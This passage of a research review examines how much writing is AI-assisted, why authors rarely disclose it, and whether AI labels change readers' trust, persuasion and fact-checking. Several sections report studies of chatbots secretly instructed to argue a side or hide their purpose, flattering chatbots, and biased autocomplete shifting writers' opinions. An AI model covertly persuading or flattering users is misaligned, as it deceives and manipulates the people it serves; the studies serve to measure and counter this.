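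These figures are much higher than most earlier estimates. For 2024, Holzwarth and colleagues put the share at 52 percent, whereas *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) found about 12 percent across all fields. The lower figure counts only the surplus of papers that used at least two of eight marker words, so it misses AI-assisted papers that don't use them. Another method is to have models write sample papers and learn their vocabulary from those. Two teams applied it to the same set of computer science abstracts from early 2024 and got 18 and 35 percent, because they used different prompts and models.

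Word counts have their own weaknesses. The estimate rises if scientists pick up words from the AI text they read, even if nobody used a chatbot, and falls if they avoid "delves" because it has become embarrassing. Models' word choices also change. According to *Beyond Via* (2026), newer models favour "beyond" and "via" in titles, and those words became unusually common only in 2025. The baseline, a straight line extended from 2022, also becomes less reliable every year. Still, the high estimate roughly matches a mid-2025 survey in which over 70 percent of respondents said they used AI to help with writing.

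A single edited paragraph may be enough for a paper to count toward the 89 percent estimate, so the figure is not the share of text that AI wrote. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that, among passages of equal length in December 2025, AI had a part in 68 percent of those from discussion sections and 32 percent of those from methods sections. Scientists interpret their results in discussion sections, so AI wording is most likely to come with ideas from AI there, but word counts can't show whether the ideas came from AI.

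| Texts | Who disclosed AI use | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|---|
| US newspapers, summer 2025 (Russell and colleagues) | 7 of 200 flagged articles | 9.1% of all articles flagged |
| JAMA Network submissions, September 2023 to May 2025 (Perlis and colleagues) | 2.7% of manuscripts; 3.3% in the longer count | None for these manuscripts |
| BMJ Group submissions, 2024 (AlFayyad and colleagues) | 5.7% of manuscripts | 28–76% in earlier studies |
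| *JAMA Network Open* articles, 2022 to March 2025 (Wolfrath and colleagues) | 6 of 195 flagged articles | 11.3% flagged in March 2025 |
| Cancer research submissions, 2024 (Evanko and Di Natale) | Fewer than 25% of authors | 23% of abstracts flagged |
| Biomedical papers, 2025 (Holzwarth and colleagues) | Not counted | 77% of papers |

### Do journal policies change what authors do?

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) compared 5,114 journals, about 70 percent of which had an AI policy in January 2025. Nearly all of these policies required disclosure. AI text increased at the same pace in journals with and without a policy, but this is weak evidence against the policies because most of them allow AI help with writing and were never meant to reduce it. He and Bu also did not know when each journal adopted its policy, and some policies may have been too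 recent to affect the papers.

He and Bu found that only 76 of 75,172 papers published since 2023 disclosed AI help with writing. The rate had risen to 0.43 percent by early 2025, but about 40 papers then showed statistical signs of AI for each one that disclosed it. Two-thirds of the 76 were in journals with a policy, which is roughly the share to expect if the policies had no effect. The count may be too low because He and Bu searched only the methods and acknowledgments, and some publishers, such as Elsevier, print a separate declaration.

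The cancer journals' ban on reviewers using AI had a brief effect. Evanko and Di Natale found that AI text in reviews dropped in the last quarter of 2023, just after the ban, and then began rising again.

Disclosure rates are more encouraging in computer science. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found disclosures in 40 percent of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language technology conference, and in 64 percent of submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. ICLR required disclosure for 2026, and for 2027 it made a section on AI use compulsory in every paper. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, read that section in 160 submissions and found none that reported using no AI.

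AI use also grew between the two meetings, so the new section doesn't account for the whole increase. But it probably helped, because an author who wants to hide her use of AI would now have to write something false in a paper that her colleagues can read. Under the old rule she could leave the statement out, and readers could not tell whether she had used no AI or had ignored the rule.

Authors in this field, who know AI unusually well, also used the section to disclose more than help with language. In 61 of the 160 papers (38 percent), they reported either that AI had contributed to the research, for example with ideas or analysis, or that it had done research tasks largely on its own. The 61 include papers in which AI only ran experiments or interpreted results, so the figure is not a count of AI-originated ideas.

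### Why people say nothing

Some authors fear that disclosure will count against them. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that journals seldom explain how they treat a disclosure, so an author may worry that a well-written paper will get a lower score if she admits that AI polished it. Experiments also show that disclosing AI use tends to lower readers' trust in the person who discloses it.

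Leysen and colleagues tested part of this fear on AI reviewers, which conferences increasingly use alongside people. They took 150 ICLR submissions, changed only the statement about AI use, and had six AI models rate each version. Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference. But all six models gave lower ratings on average when the statement said that AI had done everything, and three gave significantly lower ratings when it said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments. In a simulated conference with a single AI reviewer, the significant penalties for disclosing an agent's work caused an extra 8 to 18 percent of accepted papers to be rejected. Human reviewers may behave differently, but if they don't, authors who rely most on AI have the strongest reason not to disclose it.

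Other authors don't know what they are supposed to disclose. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences had a disclosure policy, and that none of the field's four main societies specified what details a statement should contain. They also asked 109 researchers how necessary disclosure was for 21 tasks. On average, respondents thought authors should usually disclose that AI had proposed a hypothesis, sometimes that it had helped to find a research topic, and rarely that it had made a paper easier to read. Opinions varied widely and barely matched practice, since polishing text was among the uses authors disclosed most often.

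An author can easily talk herself out of disclosing an idea that came from AI. Suppose a biologist has a conversation with a chatbot that could be described either as proposing a hypothesis about gut bacteria or as only pointing her towards them as a topic. She ought to mention a hypothesis, but if she tells herself that the chatbot only suggested a topic, disclosure seems optional. In a survey of 777 researchers that Mohapatra and Pruthi cite, possible reasons for not disclosing AI use included having decided for oneself that the use was appropriate and thinking of AI as a normal tool.

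Authors also risk little by not disclosing their use of AI. *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature* (Glynn, 2024) collected 500 published examples of suspected undeclared AI text, most of them recognisable because they contained phrases typical of a chatbot. If editors and reviewers miss those phrases, an author who removes them can reasonably expect to go undetected. An editor who does suspect AI use can't prove it with a detector, because detectors make false accusations, as one in ten was in the example above. Few newspapers in the audit had a public rule that they could have enforced.

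### What would raise compliance

The ICLR results suggest requiring a statement from everyone, including those who used no AI. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal *JCI Insight* now do this for every paper they publish (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*). But BMJ Group's rule was compulsory too, and authors disclosed AI use in only 5.7 percent of manuscripts. The ICLR and BMJ Group cases differ in field and date as well as in the form of the statement, so the form is worth testing by itself. A publisher with dozens of journals could ask a random half of its authors whether they had used AI and ask the other half to mark where they had used it on a list of tasks, then compare both sets of answers with an estimate of AI use based on the manuscripts' wording.

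The list of AI uses to disclose should include generating ideas. Caparelli Piochi, like Ye, objects to a single question covering every kind of use, and authors who think the question is about grammar have little reason to take it seriously. Mohapatra and Pruthi propose dividing tasks into those that authors must disclose, those they should, and those they may. Requiring disclosure for hypotheses and making it optional for polishing would match what their respondents expected. Readers would also have fewer statements about minor edits to read before finding one that matters.

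Authors' fear of being penalized for disclosure is harder to remove. The two JCI journals say that there should be no "penalty" for using AI, and Matsubara would like other journals to promise the same. Such a promise is easy to make, but an editor can't enforce it on a reviewer who quietly marks a paper down. Journals could instead show reviewers the disclosure statement only after they have rated the paper. Reviewers would then have to go back and look harder at any part AI had produced. This is extra work for people who are mostly unpaid, but it seems worth it for honest statements.

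Some checking is probably also necessary. Editors can use a detector to decide which authors to question, as long as they don't treat a flag as proof. To check for AI ideas that authors have put into their own words, a journal could ask a small random sample of authors for their chat logs after acceptance. It could treat a false statement about AI use more severely than forgetting to disclose it.

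Newspapers could start with their guest writers, who produced most of the flagged opinion pieces. Russell and colleagues recommend that editors collect a statement about AI use with every outside submission, and that reporters keep notes or logs of theirs. Opinion editors already ask guests about conflicts of interest, so they could easily also ask whether AI contributed to the argument or the wording.

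## Does telling readers about AI change what they believe?

Suppose the newspaper asks its columnist about AI and prints her answer under the column on free buses: "A chatbot suggested the central argument of this piece." Some readers may trust her or the newspaper less. Some may find the argument less convincing and go on supporting free fares. Others may check the transit agency's budget to see whether the argument holds. Only checking helps anyone catch a mistake, but people who argue about labels often treat all three responses as one effect. A reader can think less of the columnist and still accept her argument, or doubt every claim in the column without getting better at spotting a wrong one.

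### Trust in whoever discloses

People who disclose that they used AI tend to be trusted less. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this effect, covering many kinds of work. Students trusted a professor 16 percent less when they learned he had used AI for grading, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Investors trusted firms 18 percent less if their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less. Trust fell less among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it still fell. Whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory made no difference. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to doubts about legitimacy, meaning whether using AI is a proper way to do the job.

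In *Or They Could Just Not Use It?*, Toff and Simon (2024) showed Americans AI-generated news articles with and without a label saying that AI had produced them. On average, readers trusted the labelled news less, although they did not rate the articles as less accurate or less fair. Most of this loss of trust disappeared when an article listed its sources. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a similar result by Rae, who found that an AI label did not change people's trust in the quality of a text but made its creator seem less qualified and less hard-working.

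Reviews disagree about how general the penalty is. Kim, Lee and Park (2026) pooled 31 studies of news and found a small but statistically significant loss of credibility for articles labelled as AI-written. Liçenji and Hoxha (2026) reviewed 47 studies and found no consistent penalty. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a single experiment can easily miss a small effect that shows up when researchers pool many. Liçenji and Hoxha also point out that only ten of their studies tested disclosures, and that most of those found no effect or one that depended on circumstances. The rest mainly compared stories attributed to AI with stories attributed to people, whereas a newspaper has to decide whether to print a notice.

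Kim, Lee and Park also found that the penalty was larger when a person had actually written the article, so readers were almost certainly reacting to the label rather than to flaws in AI writing.

The effect of a disclosure also depends on its wording and level of detail. In a 2026 study described in Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*, people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than ones labelled "AI-assisted". *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared a one-line notice with a detailed account of how a newsroom had used AI. Both led more readers to check the article's sources, and the detailed account had the larger effect, but it was also the only one that reduced trust. About two-thirds of the participants still said they preferred the detailed version.

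There is less evidence from working newsrooms. Ten newsrooms added AI disclosures to real stories for a project by Trusting News, an organisation that advises journalists, and invited readers to answer a survey. According to Trusting News' *Disclose AI use (even if it hurts trust)*, 42 percent of respondents were less likely to trust the story after seeing the disclosure and 30 percent were more likely to. The respondents were volunteers reporting their own reactions, and there was no comparison group, so the figures are weak evidence of how disclosure affects the average reader. They do suggest that it can increase some readers' trust.

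### Does a label weaken the argument?

AI can be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, ordinary people moved their partners' ratings by 4.7 points, and champion debaters, who had picked the issues and prepared for hours, moved them by 8.3. AI moved ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

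AI's advantage over human debaters seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and only equalled debaters who had trained against it. The effect also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a later survey, typically ten months after the conversation. Participants were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI, so the results show how much influence a label would have to counteract but give no evidence about the effect of labels themselves.

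For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a message in July 2024 that supported one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the messages, but some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, some that it was a human policy expert, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points out of 100 on average, and the label made no significant difference to this increase.

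Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6 percent believed it, so they had not ignored it. The comparison between the AI label and no label matters most, because a newspaper that didn't disclose its use of AI would print the text without a label. The estimated difference was 0.11 points, with a 95 percent range from −1.73 to 1.96. Even at the bottom of that range, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the message's effect. Older people, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people had firm views, so a label might matter more on a subject like abortion, where readers may be looking for a reason to reject the other side's case.

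Two years later, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, got the same result with live conversations. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. With no notice, the chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points. With a prominent AI label modelled on the EU's design, it moved opinion by 13.1 points. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose. In that group, opinion moved by only 6.3 points.

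The label may have failed because it told people nothing new. Between 98 and 99 percent of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they had talked to an AI. That does not explain the result of Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, where only 31 percent of the people who saw no author guessed that the message came from AI. Together, the experiments suggest that an argument becomes much less persuasive when people know what the AI was trying to do, but only slightly less when they just know it came from AI.

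Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a general warning made people less easily persuaded by AI. Before a political conversation with an AI, some of their 3,208 American participants read that such systems can follow instructions to persuade and may present one side of an issue. The warning cut the change in their views by 48 percent. Also telling them which side the AI would take made no significant difference. Warned participants' trust in generative AI as a whole fell by less than one point out of 100, which could easily be chance.

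*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on a chatbot that flattered its users, with 2,610 participants. A plain notice that it was an AI changed nothing. Labels that warned of the flattery made people trust the chatbot somewhat less and consider it less objective, but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them. Perhaps people find it easier to resist an argument against their opinion than one that supports it.

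Unlike users of these chatbots, readers of an opinion column already know that somebody is trying to persuade them, so a notice saying so would add little. They may not know whether anyone else had an interest in the argument, as drug companies did in the physician's op-ed in STAT. The columnist could disclose that a chatbot gave her the argument about bus services, but if its developer had instructed it to oppose free public services, she couldn't disclose that because she would have no way of knowing.

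### Eight weeks of covert argument

An experiment from November 2026 seems at first to show that AI persuades better when it argues openly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, they randomly divided the users into groups. For one group, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against each user's opinion of universal basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used the chatbot without this instruction, and at the end of the eight weeks some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

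The covert arguments moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The first figure has a range of −1.6 to 3.7, so the covert arguments may have had no effect on that question. On a combined measure of three questions, their effect was small and just statistically significant. The table gives this measure in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's views vary.

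| | Covert arguments | Open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Ordinary use over eight weeks | One chat within a survey |
| Who encountered the subject | 60 percent of the group, at least once | Everyone who had the chat |
| Amount of text | Typically 54 words about basic income per conversation | 212 words |
| When researchers measured views | At the end of the eight weeks | Straight after the chat |
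| Change in views | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |

Any of these differences could account for part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimated that the covert arguments moved the people who received them by 0.068 standard deviations, so the small number of opportunities explains some of the gap but not most of it. Among people for whom the subject had come up within a day of the final survey, the estimate was 0.14, which suggests that the effect fading over time explains some more. A passing remark in a chat about household bills is also a much weaker argument than a whole conversation.

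Disclosure does not appear to explain any of the gap, because both groups received much the same disclosure. All participants knew they were using an AI and had agreed to a study in which they might encounter persuasive material. To measure the effect of disclosure, researchers have to vary the notice and keep the conversation the same. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did this and found that disclosing the chatbot's purpose made it less persuasive.

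The experiment's lesson for disclosure is that recognising an attempt at persuasion is evidently not enough to resist it. People in the open conversation rated the chatbot 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them than other participants rated a chat about autumn, and it still changed many of their minds. Users in the covert group noticed much less, but they found their chatbot slightly more biased and were slightly less keen to go on using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would find it hard to persuade its users both strongly and secretly.

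That conclusion is reassuring about chatbots but less so about newspaper columns. The chatbot had to wait until basic income fit the conversation, and raised it in only about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations. Everyone who reads the column about free buses gets the chatbot's full argument, from a writer they may have trusted for years.

### Telling true claims from false ones

If labels are to help with oversight, readers who see them should get better at separating true claims from false ones. Researchers call this ability discernment, and a simple way to measure it is:

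discernment = average accuracy rating of true claims − average accuracy rating of false claims

Suppose readers rate true headlines 70 out of 100 for accuracy and false ones 50. Their discernment is the difference, 20 points. If a label lowers both ratings by ten points, to 60 and 40, readers are more sceptical but no better at telling true headlines from false ones, because the difference is still 20.

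*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reported two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" made people rate headlines as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether the headlines were true or false and whether AI or a person had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". In two earlier experiments with 4,034 Americans, co-authored by Pennycook (2022), attributing headlines to AI similarly made people more likely to reject both true and false headlines.

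Altay and Gilardi's second experiment helps to explain this. They gave some participants a definition of "AI-generated", ranging from AI that had only improved the style to AI that had chosen the topic and written the whole article. According to The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated*, people became sceptical only if they saw the strongest definition or none. Readers who see a label without a definition apparently assume that no person was involved, which would be wrong for every sentence of the column about free buses.

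Gallegos and colleagues, by contrast, found that labels had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the policy messages were. The results may differ because readers of a headline have little to go on besides the label, while a full message gives them reasons to weigh. If so, labels should matter less for opinion columns than for their headlines.

A label can also affect how readers judge the texts around it. When only some items on a page carry a warning about their credibility, readers find the others more believable, even after researchers explain how the warnings work. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes this as an "implied truth effect". That research concerned warnings about disputed claims, but AI labels may have a similar effect. If so, labelling some articles would make the unlabelled ones more believable, including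 any false claims in them. The danger would be greater where labels are rare, as they are in American newspapers, because readers may assume that a person wrote anything unlabelled.

Labels that warn of harm might work better than labels that only describe a post's origin. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) is one of the studies of labels on social media. According to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), both kinds of label reduce belief in misleading posts, but labels that mention a risk of being misled do more to discourage people from sharing them. However, a platform can only apply such a label sensibly after somebody has judged the post, and at that point it could just as well publish a correction.

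The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific consortium based in Switzerland, pooled 24 publications with 33,801 participants. The Social Science Research Council's *The Persuasive Risks of Generative AI Misinformation and the Evidence on Countermeasures* reports that the panel found labels modestly reduced the credibility of AI misinformation on average, but that the results varied too much to rely on labels alone. Giving people relevant information beforehand worked more consistently. Valenzuela and Herasimenka, who both work with the panel, put the effect at 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (2026). The information can be as simple as a reminder that AI systems make errors. Like Orchinik and Rand's warning, such a reminder may also make people doubt things that are true, which a drop in belief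 in false claims does not rule out.

Readers could use help spotting false claims. In the conversations Hackenburg and colleagues studied, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether the listener felt lied to (0.05, where 1 would be perfect). People felt they had learned as much from false claims as from accurate ones. The increase in source-checking in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* is the most hopeful result so far, because checking is what a label is supposed to encourage. But a reader who opens a source may still misread it or notice only what she expected to find.

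### Why honest outlets may lose

An editor who has read this research might decide to keep quiet. Let *d* be the trust a newspaper loses by disclosing AI use, *e* the trust it loses if someone else exposes it, and *p* the chance of exposure. A newspaper that cares only about trust will stay silent if:

p × e < d

Schilke and Reimann found that AI use reduces trust more when a third party exposes it than when the user discloses it. If exposure reduces trust twice as much, a columnist keeps more trust on average by staying silent, unless the chance of exposure is above 50 percent. If the chance is only 5 percent, exposure would have to reduce trust more than twenty times as much as disclosure for disclosure to be the better choice. When a columnist takes an idea from AI but writes the sentences herself, the chance is close to zero, because a detector would classify them as human-written.

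Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose two newspapers in the same city use AI in the same way and only one prints a notice. That newspaper loses some trust, and its rival's articles may look more reliable beside the labelled ones. Readers who want to avoid AI would then switch to the newspaper that uses it without saying so.

One reply is that a newspaper can reduce *d* by choosing its words carefully. Toff and Simon's list of sources removed most of the penalty, and Liçenji and Hoxha found scepticism more likely when a disclosure implied full automation and did not mention human oversight. An editor who has checked an article should therefore say so, although an editor who hasn't could print the same sentence.

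Another response is to make disclosure mandatory. Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclose AI use are trusted less even when they have no choice about disclosing, so a mandate would not remove the penalty. But it would apply the penalty to every newspaper that uses AI, so an honest one would no longer lose readers to a rival that hides its AI use. This works only if someone catches newspapers that break the rule, which brings back the problem of *p*. The EU's exemption for text that an editor has reviewed avoids part of the difficulty, because a careful newspaper doesn't have to print a label. Without a label, though, its readers don't learn that it used AI.

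Some of the loss of trust may also be justified. In the audit of American newspapers, false or invented claims were far more common in articles flagged as AI-generated than in the others. Readers are right to be warier of such articles, and a newspaper isn't entitled to trust that depends on readers not knowing it used AI. But labels also make readers warier of careful work.

The penalty could also shrink as people get used to AI. In the Trusting News survey, people who used AI more in daily life reacted better to disclosures. But Reimann told the University of Arizona that even frequent users who knew AI well lost trust in people who disclosed using it. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less* leaves open whether the penalty will shrink.

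Trusting News says newsrooms should disclose AI use even if doing so hurts them. This seems ethically right, since readers are entitled to know things that don't flatter the newspaper. But an editor whose subscriptions are falling will need another reason, and the most practical one would be evidence that disclosure helps readers form accurate beliefs.

### How to find out whether labels help readers check

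The experiments above tested labels on whole texts, images or chatbots. None tested the effect of telling readers that a person wrote a column and a chatbot supplied its main argument, so they don't show whether the sentence under the bus column would help.

Researchers could take twenty opinion columns built on arguments from chatbots and introduce one serious factual error into half of them. Every reader would get links to the relevant documents, such as the transit agency's budget, and could open them or not. The researchers would randomly assign readers to one of four versions:

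- no notice;
- a general notice, "This column was made with AI";
- a specific notice saying which argument came from a chatbot and what the columnist did to check it;
- a reminder that columns can contain mistakes, with no mention of AI.

The last version is needed to tell whether readers checked more because they had heard about AI or because any reminder would have made them more careful.

After each column, readers would rate the accuracy of several claims, including any false one, and say how much they trusted the columnist and what they thought of the policy. The researchers could measure trust, persuasion and discernment in the same people, and use the links to see whether anyone had looked at the budget. To test the effect on unlabelled text, they could show half the readers a page where every column carried its notice and the other half a page where only some did. Afterwards they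 would have to tell everyone which claims were false.

The experiment would need just over 3,100 people, about as many as Velez and colleagues recruited. This assumes that readers' discernment scores have a standard deviation of 25 points and that the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Each group would then need about 390 people, and testing four versions on two kinds of page would take eight groups.

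If the specific notice improved discernment more than the plain reminder did, editors would have a good reason to print it even though it lowers trust. If the reminder worked just as well, editors could help readers check a column by linking to the budget, and would need another reason to tell readers about the chatbot.

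## Can attribution show how far AI shapes public debate?

A reader of the column on free buses wants to know whether to believe it. An auditor has a wider interest. She wants to know how much of the whole argument about free buses came from AI, and whether thirty columnists agree because they each thought about it or because they asked the same chatbot. To find out, she needs five things:

1. System: which model and version the writer used, and what instructions the model had.
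2. Stage: whether AI suggested the topic, supplied the argument, found the evidence, wrote the text or corrected the spelling.
3. Claims: which particular statements came from AI.
4. Audience: how many people read the piece.
5. Comparison without AI: what the writer would have argued otherwise.

| What the auditor needs | Byline | Disclosure | AI detector | Provenance record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
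| System | No | Sometimes | No | Usually, though rarely the developer's instructions |
| Stage | No | Sometimes | No | Yes, for work done on the recorded tool |
| Claims | No | Rarely | No, only passages that AI probably worded | Often, if someone reads it |
| Audience | No | No | No | No |
| Comparison without AI | No | No | Only for wording, by testing texts from before chatbots | No |

Publishers know how many people open each article, so the auditor could get audience figures from them. For a comparison without AI, the auditor needs an experiment or data from before the tool existed.

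Even a good disclosure is incomplete. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who tested labels on chatbots, name three AI models in their acknowledgments and say they used them for editing, interface design and code. An auditor can learn from this which models were used and for which tasks, but not which sentences the models changed.

### Why counting disclosures misleads

The simplest audit would count disclosures. But the count depends on how honest writers are as well as on how much they use AI:

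share of articles with a disclosure = share that used AI × share of those that disclosed it

If 9 percent of articles use AI and 5 percent of those say so, an auditor who counts only disclosures would report that 0.45 percent of articles are AI-assisted (0.09 × 0.05). That is about one in 220, when the true share is about one in 11. Russell and colleagues found similar figures in American newspapers.

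Comparing newspapers by their disclosures can even rank them in the wrong order. Suppose newspaper A uses AI in 5 percent of its articles and discloses it in 40 percent of those articles, while newspaper B uses AI in 30 percent and discloses it in 2 percent of those. Disclosures then appear on 2 percent of A's articles and 0.6 percent of B's. A seems to use AI more than three times as often as B, although B uses it six times as often as A.

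The auditor could try to correct B's count by dividing it by B's disclosure rate. To estimate that rate, she might check 200 of B's pieces that she knows are AI-assisted and find four disclosures. That is 2 percent, but with so few disclosures the true rate could be from 0.8 to 5 percent, which would put B's use of AI between 12 and 75 percent. Whatever method identified the 200 pieces would probably give her a better estimate of AI use than the disclosures would.

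Disclosures also give a distorted picture of what people use AI for. According to *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, about 80 percent of disclosures in a small sample of papers mentioned proofreading and editing, and about 3.5 percent mentioned generating text, a ratio of 23 to 1. In a Springer Nature survey, 28 percent of researchers had used AI for editing and 8 percent for drafting, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. The samples differ, but researchers seem more willing to disclose editing than drafting, even though drafting matters more to an auditor.

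### Detecting ideas instead of wording

In August 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* published an op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller that the detector Pangram classified as entirely AI-generated. "Of course I used AI", he replied. Paul Gigot, who edits the paper's opinion pages, said what mattered was whether an op-ed "reflects an author's original argument". Gigot offered no chat log or other record to show that Druckenmiller's did.

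*IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recounts the episode and presents a detector meant for this question. The detector, also called IdeaLens, uses a language model to reduce a text to an outline. Each item in the outline gives the role of a passage, such as evaluating an event, and a short description of its content. The researchers trained the detector on outlines of about 840,000 web documents that Pangram had classified as human or AI-generated. They paraphrased the outlines first so that the detector had to rely mainly on the content.

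They then tested texts whose ideas and words came from different sources. When a model wrote from only a topic, IdeaLens attributed the ideas to AI 95 percent of the time. When a model wrote from a full outline of a human text, IdeaLens did so only 7 percent of the time, while Pangram still flagged 92 percent of the texts. For the opposite case, 17 computer scientists wrote 50 stories from outlines of AI-generated stories, without seeing the originals. IdeaLens flagged 68 percent of these stories and Pangram 8 percent.

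This is a real advance on detectors that look only at wording, but it still missed about a third of the stories. IdeaLens would probably do worse on the column about free buses, because it judges the outline of a whole text and only one argument in the column came from a chatbot. It also tends to score ideas as human when they cite specific sources or discuss drawbacks, and a columnist who properly checks a chatbot's argument adds both. IdeaLens flagged the ideas in Druckenmiller's op-ed as AI-generated, but Rajendhran and colleagues say this is a prediction, not direct evidence of how he wrote it.

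Repeated rewording makes it harder to tell whether an idea came from an AI. Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2025), in *The Erosion of LLM Signatures*, took research problems from 846 computer science papers, had AI models propose solutions, and trained classifiers to distinguish these from the solutions in the papers. The best classifier scored 92 out of 100 on summaries of the ideas, but only 63 after further rounds of paraphrasing, when guessing would score about 50. Rewriting for non-experts, as columnists do with technical arguments, hid the source most effectively. These classifiers were much smaller than IdeaLens and worked directly from the wording, so a newer system might do better on paraphrased text.

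### How AI changes what writers argue

AI can affect a text even if the writer accepts none of its sentences. In two experiments published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side. A survey afterwards showed that their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reported that most participants were unaware of the bias.

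Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not stop the AI's suggestions from changing their opinions. The suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. A warning did help in Orchinik and Rand's experiment on political conversations with AI. Perhaps people find it harder to guard against an argument they are helping to write.

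AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) described an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues as the first to show that writing with AI can sway the writer. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues examined the logs of 1,291 writing sessions from that experiment to see how this happens. Participants had written about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that praised social media, some had one that criticised it, and 462 had none.

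Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness, multiplied the odds that the topic would appear in a participant's essay by 3.97. The odds still rose by a factor of 1.65 when only the words participants typed themselves were counted. If 10 percent of people would write about loneliness without a suggestion, about 31 percent would after seeing one. In text they typed themselves, the same starting share of 10 percent would rise to about 15 percent. A detector that recognised every accepted suggestion would therefore still miss some of the assistant's influence.

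Bhat and colleagues also replayed new writing sessions to 19 participants and asked what they had been thinking. One said they would not have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the suggestions. Another disliked the assistant's cheerful view of social media and argued against it, so the assistant had influenced the topic of a passage that contradicted it. Participants still felt in control, because they could always reject or edit a suggestion. Bhat and colleagues don't claim that the logs prove cause and effect. They also studied an old model that they had deliberately made opinionated, and a more neutral one might steer people less.

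AI can also change how strong an opinion seems. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to write paragraphs on political proposals. An AI model then wrote another version of each paragraph from the writer's rating, bullet points or full paragraph. Writers could edit the AI version but did so only 23 percent of the time, and they preferred it to their own 63 percent of the time.

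Readers who did not know about the AI judged the writers of the AI versions to be 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. Most writers had said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme. But when Röttger and colleagues warned a new group of writers about this, those writers edited no more often and liked the AI versions just as much. The AI versions also moved readers' opinions by 1.4 points more than the human versions did.

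A byline on one of these paragraphs would be correct, since the writer had approved the text, and so would an "Edited with AI" label. But an auditor who collected a thousand such paragraphs would overestimate how extreme the public's views were, and she couldn't detect the error from the bylines or the labels.

### Do writers who use AI have fewer ideas between them?

An argument that improves one column may make the debate poorer if everyone uses it. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) reviewed research from several fields and warned that people who rely on the same few models may come to write and reason more alike.

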